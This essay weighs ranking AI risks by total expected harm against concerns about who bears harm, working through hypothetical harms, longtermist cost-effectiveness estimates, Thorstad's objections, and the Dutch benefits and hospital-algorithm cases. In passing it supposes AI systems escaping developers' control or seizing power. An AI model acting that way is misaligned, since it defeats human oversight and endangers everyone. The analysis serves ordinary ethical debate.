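# Total expected harm and the distribution of harm in ranking AI risks

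## How AI risks are ranked, and what a total leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) can wrongly flag benefits claimants for fraud, and more capable systems might one day help a terrorist design a virus or escape their developers' control. No government, company or charity has the money and staff to prevent every such harm, so each has to choose which to work on first. One method, common among people who worry about catastrophes, is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size, add the results over everyone affected, and start with the harm that has the largest total. Scholars of fairness and justice object that the total does not show who gets hurt, how badly each person is hurt, or how well off they were beforehand.

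Part of this disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much damage existing AI systems do. The rest is about a problem that philosophers and economists were studying long before the debate about AI. A government faces this problem when it weighs medical care today against preparations for an unlikely pandemic, an example Francis (2024) gives in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*.

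### Expected harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event and the probability of that event. The meaning that matters for ranking is the statistical expectation value, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear power plants, brought this usage into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

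To write it as a formula, let $s$ stand for a possible outcome and $p_s$ for its probability. Let $h_i(s)$ be the welfare that person $i$ loses in that outcome, compared with a world without the hazard. The expected harm is then

$$H = \sum_s p_s \sum_i h_i(s).$$

The inner sum adds up everyone's losses in one outcome, and the outer sum weights each outcome by its probability. A ranking lists hazards from the largest $H$ to the smallest. If some hazards cost more to prevent than others, the ranking should instead compare the expected harm averted per dollar.

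In an example from Francis, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and a hundred Texans face certain death. A rescuer can remove the danger to New York or save the Texans, but not both. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation (8,000,000 divided by 10,000), against 100 in Texas, so a ranking by expected deaths favors New York by eight to one. But if the rescuer protects New York, the Texans die, and there is a 9,999-in-10,000 chance that nobody is saved.

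### Three harms to compare

In a hypothetical society, one million people have a welfare of 50, and the other 4,000, who are poor and live on state benefits, have a welfare of 20. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes, on a single scale for everyone, with zero for someone who has lost everything. Three AI harms threaten this society. Each would cost the same to prevent, and the budget covers only one.

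- Harm A is a faulty benefits system. It will certainly cut each of the 4,000 claimants from 20 to 10.
- Harm B is a catastrophe. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone, claimants included, falls to zero.
- Harm C is a nuisance. Each of the million will certainly lose 0.045.

The baseline for all three is a world in which none occurs. For now, the totals include only harm to people already alive. If B meant human extinction, one might also count the generations who would never be born, which could make its total far larger.

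| Harm | Who stands to lose | Loss to each | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 people at welfare 20 | 10 | 1 | 40,000 |
| B | Everyone | 50 for the million, 20 for the claimants | 1 in 1,000 | 50,080 |
| C | 1,000,000 people at welfare 50 | 0.045 | 1 | 45,000 |

B ranks first by expected harm, followed by C and then A. The totals were chosen to be close so that giving extra weight to the badly off, or not adding up tiny losses, can change the order.

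*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes two real counterparts to Harm A. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, leading to wrongful accusations and devastating financial consequences. Australia's "robodebt" system miscalculated social security overpayments and was used to pursue vulnerable people for the money. An investigator could in principle estimate the size of Harm A from case files. The 1-in-1,000 figure for Harm B is assumed, and any real estimate would be a judgment about something that has never happened.

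### What drops out of the sum

Aggregation means adding harms to different people into one total, so that many small harms can outweigh a few large ones. In Harm C, for example, each person loses less than a twentieth of a unit of welfare, yet the total loss is greater than the claimants' total loss under A.

Total expected harm leaves out how the harm is distributed, including which people bear it, how much each of them bears, and how well off they were before. A loss of 10 units to each of 4,000 claimants and a loss of 0.04 units to each of a million people both add up to 40,000. A policymaker who sees only the total cannot tell a concentrated harm, in which a small number of people each lose a lot, from a loss that hardly anyone would notice.

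The probability of harm can also be concentrated on one person or spread across many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimizing them means exposing the one person, who will very likely die. Many people would rather spread the danger, but comparing expected deaths doesn't account for that preference.

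One can judge an option ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the possible final outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers at random to die. Each person's ex ante risk is only 1 in 10,000, but every possible outcome considered ex post includes 800 deaths.

For a plain total the choice of standpoint makes no difference, because the two sums in the formula can change places:

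$$H = \sum_i \Big( \sum_s p_s\, h_i(s) \Big).$$

The expression in brackets is one person's expected loss, so adding up people's prospects gives the same number as averaging over outcomes. The two approaches can give different results once a view gives extra weight to large losses or to people who are badly off, because a small chance of a huge loss is then no longer equivalent to a certain small loss. Harms B and C show how large the difference can be. Under B, each of the million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 0.05. Under C, each has a certain loss of 0.045. Each person's prospects are almost the same in both cases, but B could result in everyone losing everything, while C would be a nuisance at worst.

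The distribution of harm matters in real decisions. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) begins with a recommendation on mammograms that an American health panel had to make in 2009. It illustrates a general choice between an option with a somewhat higher expected value for each person and one that leaves those who end up worst off substantially better off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto, roughly the principle that an option is better if it offers every person better prospects. Ranking by expected total harm always agrees with that principle, because if everyone's expected loss is smaller, so is the sum.

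Total expected harm also doesn't reflect whether people's misfortunes are correlated. Car accidents strike drivers more or less independently, whereas a pandemic strikes a great many people together or none. Harm B is an extreme case of correlated risk. If each of the 1,004,000 people instead had a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to zero, every individual's prospects would be the same and the expected harm would still be 50,080. But by far the most likely result under the original B is that no one is harmed, while the altered version would almost certainly ruin about a thousand people (between 940 and 1,070, with 95% probability).

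Some people try harder to avoid one large disaster than an equal expected number of scattered deaths. The Stanford entry gives the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first risk and 0.0005 for the second, so a ranking by expected deaths treats the first as twice as bad and rules out a cautious preference for avoiding the disaster. That preference can also conflict with a wish to share risks evenly. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in 1980 that the two aims always conflict when individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended his result to dependent risks, the kind that matter in actual catastrophes.

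Others defend indifference with the principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which requires treating any two cases with the same expected loss the same way, however the losses fall across the possible outcomes. Zameska rejects this principle in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Under contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and Zameska argues that only actual people can supply the reasons such a moral theory needs. If everyone draws a separate lot, somebody will in practice be ruined and owed a justification, but there may never be a victim if B strikes all or none. A reader persuaded by this has a reason to rank the altered B above the original, although their totals are identical.

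A total leaves out intention, consent and responsibility for creating the danger, which affect how bad it is to impose a risk but have nothing to do with how harm is distributed. For example, throwing a brick at someone from a tall building differs morally from throwing one without checking who is below, and according to the Stanford entry, a probability calculation probably cannot express the difference. These factors are particularly relevant to harm A, in which a public office injures people who depend on it. Still, most of the argument over AI risks has been about who bears the harm.

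### Four differences that people run together

People who argue over "present harms" and "catastrophic risks" are usually comparing something like A with something like B, which typically differ in four ways at once. A is certain and falls on a few people who are alive now and were already badly off, whereas B is improbable and would fall on many people, some of them in the future and most of them not already badly off. Any of these differences may lead one person to prefer preventing A and another to prefer preventing B, so the two can easily end up arguing about different things.

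Future harms and improbable harms are perhaps the pair most often confused, because "long-term" has come to suggest "speculative". A programmer's error in a pension formula could be certain to underpay people who are not yet born, so a harm can be remote in time without being speculative. Harm B is very improbable but threatens only people now living, so discounting it for its low probability does not by itself give a reason to care less about the future. The usual labels add to the confusion. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that bias and discrimination, usually labelled "near term", will be around for the foreseeable future, and that failures to control AI systems, labelled "long term", may do significant harm within a decade.

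Improbable harms can also have few victims. A faulty insulin pump might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one patient, whereas harm C is certain and has a million victims. So an objection to ranking B first because it is speculative does not apply to C. Someone who also objects to ranking C above A must have a different reason, presumably that small losses to many people should not add up to more than serious losses to a few.

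The victims in A are both few and badly off, and changing the case can separate these two features. If the same software fault instead hits 4,000 people from the comfortable million and cuts each of them from 50 to 40, the number of victims, the loss to each and the total of 40,000 all stay the same. Anyone who finds this harm less urgent than the original was responding at least partly to the claimants' poverty, while anyone who finds it just as urgent was responding to the concentration of the loss. The opposite case is a nuisance like C that falls on a million poor people, so that the victims are badly off but many.

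When two harms have about the same total, each victim usually loses less from the one with more victims, as with C compared to A. B is an exception, because in the bad outcome a great many people lose everything. So "the many against the few" can describe two quite different conflicts, depending on whether the many each lose less than the few or lose everything, and it is worth asking which one a speaker means.

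Present harm can fall on the well-off, as when a trading program wipes out wealthy investors' savings, and future harm can fall on the badly off, as when a credit-scoring rule shuts the poorest families of the 2050s out of borrowing. A catastrophe also harms the poor. B takes all 20 units the claimants have. They lose less than the others only because they had less, yet a straight sum gives their loss less weight.

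### Who tends to reason which way

Most of this dispute is between two research communities. AI safety, in the sense common in these debates, means keeping highly capable systems under control and preventing catastrophic misuse. AI ethics covers discrimination, privacy, accountability and other effects of systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety tradition to philosophical work on existential risk, and describe ethics as concerned with immediate, systemic and distributive harms. According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety agenda expresses mainly utilitarian values, which focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations. They associate the ethics agenda with prioritarian or egalitarian values, which focus on the people who carry the heaviest burdens.

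Some of the disagreement is about probability rather than values. Bristow and colleagues think that one of its roots is how likely people believe uncontrollable AI to be, with the ethics side rating the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. That estimate alone can determine a ranking. If the chance of B were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would be 5,008, about an eighth of A's, and B would drop from first place to last. A strict utilitarian who had to choose between A and B would then fix the benefits system. Two people can therefore share a moral theory and disagree about which harm to prevent, or reach the same priority from opposite theories.

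In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Words such as "injustice" and "disparity" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and talk of catastrophic risks almost only in the safety papers. They classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging in any depth with the other field. A language model did the scoring and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample, but their own first ratings agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern. They warn that this lack of engagement sustains caricatures, such as the idea that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist (someone who holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority) or that ethics researchers detest utilitarianism.

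*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that, among papers from ten leading conferences, 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm from AI to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of that gap comes from the study's definitions, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, focused on topics related to catastrophe, namely biological risk, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for controlling systems that may not be trustworthy. Most of the others were about understanding what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better. Some of those researchers surely have catastrophes in mind, but work of this kind does not show how they rank risks.

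AI safety and AI ethics share more researchers than the pattern of collaboration suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51% of authors with at least two papers in their sample had a record that mixed safety and ethics. The 51% probably overstates how many researchers work on both, because Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by counting keywords, and a single borrowed term was enough to make a record mixed.

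## The case for ranking by total expected harm

A utilitarian ranking orders hazards by the unweighted sum of expected welfare losses. A unit of welfare counts the same whether the person who loses it is rich or poor, and whether they are one of a few victims or one of a million. Utilitarians think fairness requires this equal weighting, because nobody's loss counts for less than anyone else's.

Suppose the fault in the benefits system could affect two regional offices, one with 4,000 claimants and one with 8,000, and there is time to fix it at only one. Every claimant affected would lose 10 units. Almost everyone would choose the larger office, and the simplest explanation is that each extra person's loss adds to the reason for acting. If losses to different people did not add up, the additional 4,000 people would make no difference to the decision, and they could fairly complain. A rule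 that ignored them could also leave twice as many people equally badly hurt.

That case is easy because every victim loses the same amount. To compare unequal losses, we can imagine someone who must choose which of the three harms to prevent without knowing who they will be in the hypothetical society, with an equal chance of being any of its 1,004,000 members. Preventing A would spare this person an expected loss of 0.040, preventing C 0.045, and preventing B 0.050. If they thought only of their own prospects, they would prevent B. The economist John Harsanyi made an argument of this kind famous in the 1950s. It leads to the utilitarian ranking because the average loss per person is the total divided by the population. But it assumes that the chooser cares only about the expected loss, and someone more anxious to avoid ending up very badly off might choose differently.

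Most people also accept duties that are hard to explain without adding up small benefits. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the examples of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a citizen deciding whether to vote, and someone deciding whether to reduce their carbon footprint. In each case the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny, yet in at least some of them the person clearly ought to act. Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is how much is at stake overall. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Preventing C instead of A would involve this, since an official could list the 4,000 claimants by name, and critics such as the philosopher Emma Curran challenge adding up small benefits in conflicts of this sort.

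### The totals, with and without future people

The expected harms are 50,080 for B, 45,000 for C and 40,000 for A, so a utilitarian with enough money to prevent only one would prevent B. With enough for two, they would also prevent C, and the claimants would still be unprotected.

Utilitarians often favor the poor in practice, because a given sum of money usually makes more difference to a poor person's life. The example measures losses in welfare, so the figure of 10 units already includes that effect. The claimants' low starting point therefore gives a utilitarian no further reason to put them first.

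B's lead is narrow. If its probability is below about 1 in 1,110, B falls behind C, and if it is below about 1 in 1,250, B also falls behind A. An analyst who overestimated the chance of catastrophe by slightly more than a quarter would therefore rank A and B in the wrong order.

Counting future people makes B's lead over A much more secure. Suppose B would end the society for good, and that without it ten more generations of the same size and welfare would follow. If each life that never begins counts as a loss, B's expected harm is eleven times as large, or 550,880, and B stays ahead of A until its probability drops below about 1 in 13,800. With a thousand further generations instead of ten, the threshold is about 1 in 1.25 million.

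This step requires a premise that the original totals did not, that it is a loss when a good life never begins. Total utilitarians accept the premise because they want total welfare to be as large as possible, whoever enjoys it. Others reply that nobody is worse off because extinction prevented them from being born.

### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI

Greaves and MacAskill made a calculation of this kind for the real world. They defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They compare spending on the far future with distributing insecticide-treated bednets to protect people from malaria now. Relying on the charity evaluator GiveWell, they estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

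Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), assumes that humans never leave Earth and last for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammalian species, with ten billion lives per century. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, would follow from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the solar system, with no chance of anything larger. Their main estimate is 10²⁴. They consider this a minimum for any reasonable estimate, because a small chance of settling the galaxy, or of creating conscious digital minds, adds an enormous number of expected lives.

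For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions mean that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. Multiplying that last figure by the expected number of future people gives the value of spending $100, measured in equivalent lives saved.

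| Estimate | Expected future people | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times as many |

These inputs are assumptions made in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work. They meant the 0.1% risk to be a very cautious estimate, since most of the expert judgments they cite fall between 1% and 10%. The claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment, made when the field was small. By their account, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation then concentrating on the problem, and it was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their argument. Further money presumably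 achieves less once the most promising projects have funding, so the 2021 figure would need rechecking before being applied to a later year.

Greaves and MacAskill also describe inputs that would reverse the result. On the restricted estimate, if the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion averts only 0.001% of that risk, $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than bednets do. They think this combination is unreasonable but acknowledge that the question is contentious. To reverse the result by changing just one input, one would have to assume that $1 billion averts fewer than one in 400,000 AI catastrophes instead of one in a hundred. An error that large would be extraordinary in a malaria program, but it is harder to rule out for research on controlling systems that nobody had yet built, particularly as some of the research might backfire. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be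 too pessimistic to think such work is as likely to do harm as good.

They made similar calculations for other hazards. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives, and the same amount spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. Both figures are below the benchmark for bednets. Of the three causes still open to a funder in 2021, only AI exceeded that benchmark on all three population estimates, and its numbers had the least evidence behind them.

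AI also differs from asteroids in that a catastrophe might leave a large population in existence for a very long time, though perhaps one made up mostly of digital minds. This could happen if an AI system seized power, or if a dictator used one to make his rule permanent. Preventing such a catastrophe would improve future lives rather than add to their number. So someone who sees no loss in extinction as such could still accept much of the argument, although some stricter views hold that one cannot compare futures containing different people. Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion would also hold if we gave extra weight to the worse off.

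Some people who accept all these figures may still balk at acting on them, because the benefit is so unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but a rescuer who takes it will almost certainly save no one. This is an objection to multiplying by probabilities at all, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

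Part of their answer is that the probabilities facing a whole society are not so extreme. A 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe is larger than the one-in-a-million risk of death from cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They are less confident about individuals, since a $10,000 donation at the same rate would change the probability by only one in ten billion. They also point out that the alternatives have drawbacks. Suppose each gamble in a series has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before but a vastly larger prize. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the last must at some step refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds. This argument has some merit, but it shows only that rejecting long shots also leads to problems.

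### Counting only people alive now

Catastrophe can rank first even if future people are given no weight, as the original total for B shows. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. Since the world's population will stay below nine billion for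 the next decade, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that time is about 1%. They note that this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

American agencies put a value on preventing deaths by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is about the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used for 2021, and its main figure was $11.8 million.

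Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Agencies discount benefits that arrive later, so Shulman and Thornley apply a high rate of 7% a year and treat the whole benefit as arriving at the end of the decade. This reduces the benefit's value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The package is therefore worth its cost even if benefits to foreigners and future generations are ignored.

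The inputs in this calculation are deliberately conservative. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely than the 0.1 used here. With the higher figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But even the 0.1-point estimate is a judgment. They support it by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.077 points, with the other conservative inputs unchanged, the package would cost more than it was worth to living Americans.

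The result also covers all three hazards together, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most about $10 billion. By the same method, the benefits to Americans now alive would justify that spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. Whether $10 billion would achieve that is again a matter of judgment, though the required reduction is small.

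If Shulman and Thornley's probabilities are even roughly right, work on preventing catastrophes matters to people now alive, because a catastrophe would kill billions of them, many of them poor. Some critics are therefore mistaken when they say the work serves only people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares only about the present generation can still dispute the probabilities or the effectiveness of the measures.

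Still, an expense can pass an American cost-benefit test without being the best way to help people now alive. Lowering the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, compared with about $4,000 for bednets. A reduction of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, still four times the cost with bednets. The AI part alone would match bednets if $10 billion lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.05 points. Benefits to people now alive can therefore justify some spending on AI catastrophes, but ranking it above every other cause requires either counting future people or being optimistic about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

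Shulman and Thornley accept that the two justifications would lead to different budgets. A government that regarded the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and they expect voters would reject this policy. It would also build more refuges in which a few survivors could restart civilization, which would protect hardly anyone now alive. But they think following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the reduction in existential risk, since it already justifies the most effective measures.

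### Objections to the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of preventing existential catastrophe are too high by many orders of magnitude. He attributes this to errors about cumulative risk, background risk and population size. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

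Humanity faces existential risk in every century, so the risk in a single century differs from the cumulative risk over all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years. Thorstad points out that reducing this century's risk does not secure all those lives, because humanity must also survive ten million later centuries. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires the risk in each century to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% per century, around a hundred thousand times higher. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little control over most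 of those centuries.

Background risk is the danger from everything a project leaves untouched. A world saved from an AI catastrophe might still succumb to a pandemic a hundred years later. If *n* people live in each century and *r* is the chance of extinction per century, the expected number of future lives is

$$n\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\cdots\right]=n\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate multiplies ten billion lives per century by ten thousand centuries, which gives a hundred trillion lives. With a 20% risk in each century, the formula gives only four centuries' worth of people, or 40 billion. Stopping the sum after ten thousand centuries makes practically no difference. Spending $100 on AI safety to reduce risk by one in a trillion then saves 0.04 lives rather than 100. That is still more than the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets, but less than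 twice as many. With a background risk of 1% per century, the $100 spent on AI safety saves about one life, and with 0.1% it saves about ten.

This calculation combines a high total risk with Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figure for AI, and few people hold both views. Ord, for instance, puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six, with most of that from the 10% he assigns to AI. If the risk from AI is 10% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still averts a hundredth of it, the estimate rises from 0.04 lives to 4. Thorstad's correction removes the astronomical numbers either way, but whether AI work still beats bednets by a wide margin depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI.

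A companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, derives a more general result from a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk. In that model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century, however high the risk was. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century, and so is halving a risk of 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century. A higher risk therefore does not make prevention more valuable, because it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards.

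The main reply is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will become very low if people survive the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* shows that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how soon that fall comes. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% thereafter, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. The paper finds little support for a rapid and permanent fall, but it explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself would cause one.

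*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, takes up that possibility and suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A benign superintelligence might neutralize the other existential risks, and so might settling space. On the restricted estimate, a 5% chance of the full hundred trillion people gives an expected five trillion people, which brings the result back up to five lives per $100. A skeptic can respond that the lack of a refutation is not a reason to assign a possibility a 5% probability. The dispute is then about how much credence to give a favorable scenario for which there is little direct evidence, and further expected-value calculations cannot settle it.

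Finally, Thorstad objects that estimates of future population often assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by about 2100 and then decline. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. With that population and Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would save between 0.02 and 0.03 lives, about the same as $100 spent on bednets.

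The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that standard population models will still apply once artificial wombs exist. Thorstad allows for uncertainty about such projections but notes that washing machines, disposable diapers and fertility treatment have not stopped birth rates from falling. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also rejects Thorstad's conclusion, starting from the possibility of around 10⁵² future people. Even a thousandth or a millionth of that number is enormous. But this reply relies on a small chance of an immense future, so it is only as strong as the case for acting on small chances of very large benefits.

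All these objections concern what goes into the sum. Thorstad assumes that a larger total of welfare is better and that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences, and he treats objections to adding up welfare separately. In the hypothetical society, such objections could lower the estimate for B or the size of the future population at stake, which might move B from first place to last. They could not move A ahead of C, because the size and probability of both harms are given. Anyone who thinks the claimants' loss of half their welfare should come before a million people's loss of 0.045 has to object to the sum itself.

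## The objection from justice: who bears the harm

Critics of ranking AI risks by total expected harm usually begin with people AI has already hurt. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives. The Chicago Crusader, an African-American newspaper, agreed with him in an editorial the next month and backed a proposal to ban artificial superintelligence. But it said that Black residents of Chicago could not wait for a global catastrophe to worry about AI, because it was already affecting their medical care, mortgages and treatment by the police.

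Complaints like this one tend to combine several of the following claims:

- The victims were already disadvantaged.
- There are few victims, and each of them loses a lot.
- The harm is a wrong, or violates someone's rights, and is not merely a cost.
- The harm is certain and documented.
- The victims did not choose the risk and do not profit from it.
- The people who rank risks do not represent the people exposed to them.

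An analyst could account for some of these objections with a weighted sum that gives some losses more weight. Some would remain whatever the weights. Several also apply to catastrophes, so they do not always favor fixing the benefits system first.

### Two documented cases

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal resembles Harm A. From 2013 the tax office used a risk-scoring model to choose which benefit applications to check, and the model gave applicants a higher score if they lacked Dutch nationality. Officials would reclaim a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. When the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, the usual estimate was about 26,000 wrongly accused parents, and the number of recognized victims later rose well above that. The model caused only part of the harm, since officials had been reclaiming money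 harshly for years before it existed, under a law that encouraged them to do so.

In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. By that measure, 26,000 parents lost €780 million, or about €45 for each of the country's 17.4 million residents. Counting the tax office's receipts as a public gain would have made the loss look even smaller, since much of the money had moved from parents to the treasury. A utilitarian can fairly reply that these sums are the wrong measure, since a total of welfare would allow for the families' poverty and include the evictions and the years of fear. The €780 million estimate was also too low, because compensation eventually cost the state several billion euros.

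The second case is software used in American hospitals to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. Patients with a risk score in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The software predicted medical costs rather than illness, and Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of equally sick white patients.

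Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those automatically selected. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its national data. A version of the algorithm that predicted both health and cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

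For every 1,000 places, the simulation moved 288 from white to Black patients. A national count of people receiving extra care would not have changed. The usual test of accuracy would not have revealed a problem either, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A measure of total welfare would have included the additional good that the places could have done for sicker patients, but it would not have shown that nearly everyone who missed out was Black.

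### Disadvantaged victims and large losses

Bristow and colleagues report a common charge against people who focus on extinction, that they overlook harms concentrated in minorities because AI is unlikely to hurt people like themselves until it hurts everyone. Members of the hypothetical society would have equally different interests:

| Harm | Expected loss to one claimant | Expected loss to one of the million |
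|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.045 |

Each of the million people gains most from preventing B and nothing from repairing the benefits system. For a claimant, repairing it is worth 500 times as much as preventing B.

A common reply is that extinction would kill the disadvantaged too. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that all other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called superintelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

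Tegmark's remark is true of a world in which extinction has happened, but a claimant has to decide beforehand what to worry about. A claimant who would lose 20 units in the catastrophe and 10 through the benefits fault, and who cared only about their own prospects, would want B prevented first only if its probability were above one half. Few researchers give an estimate that high. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who endorsed Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. At that probability, a claimant who stood to lose only one unit from the fault would want B prevented first, because their threshold is 1 in 20. The reply is therefore good when the present harm is mild, but much weaker when it ruins people.

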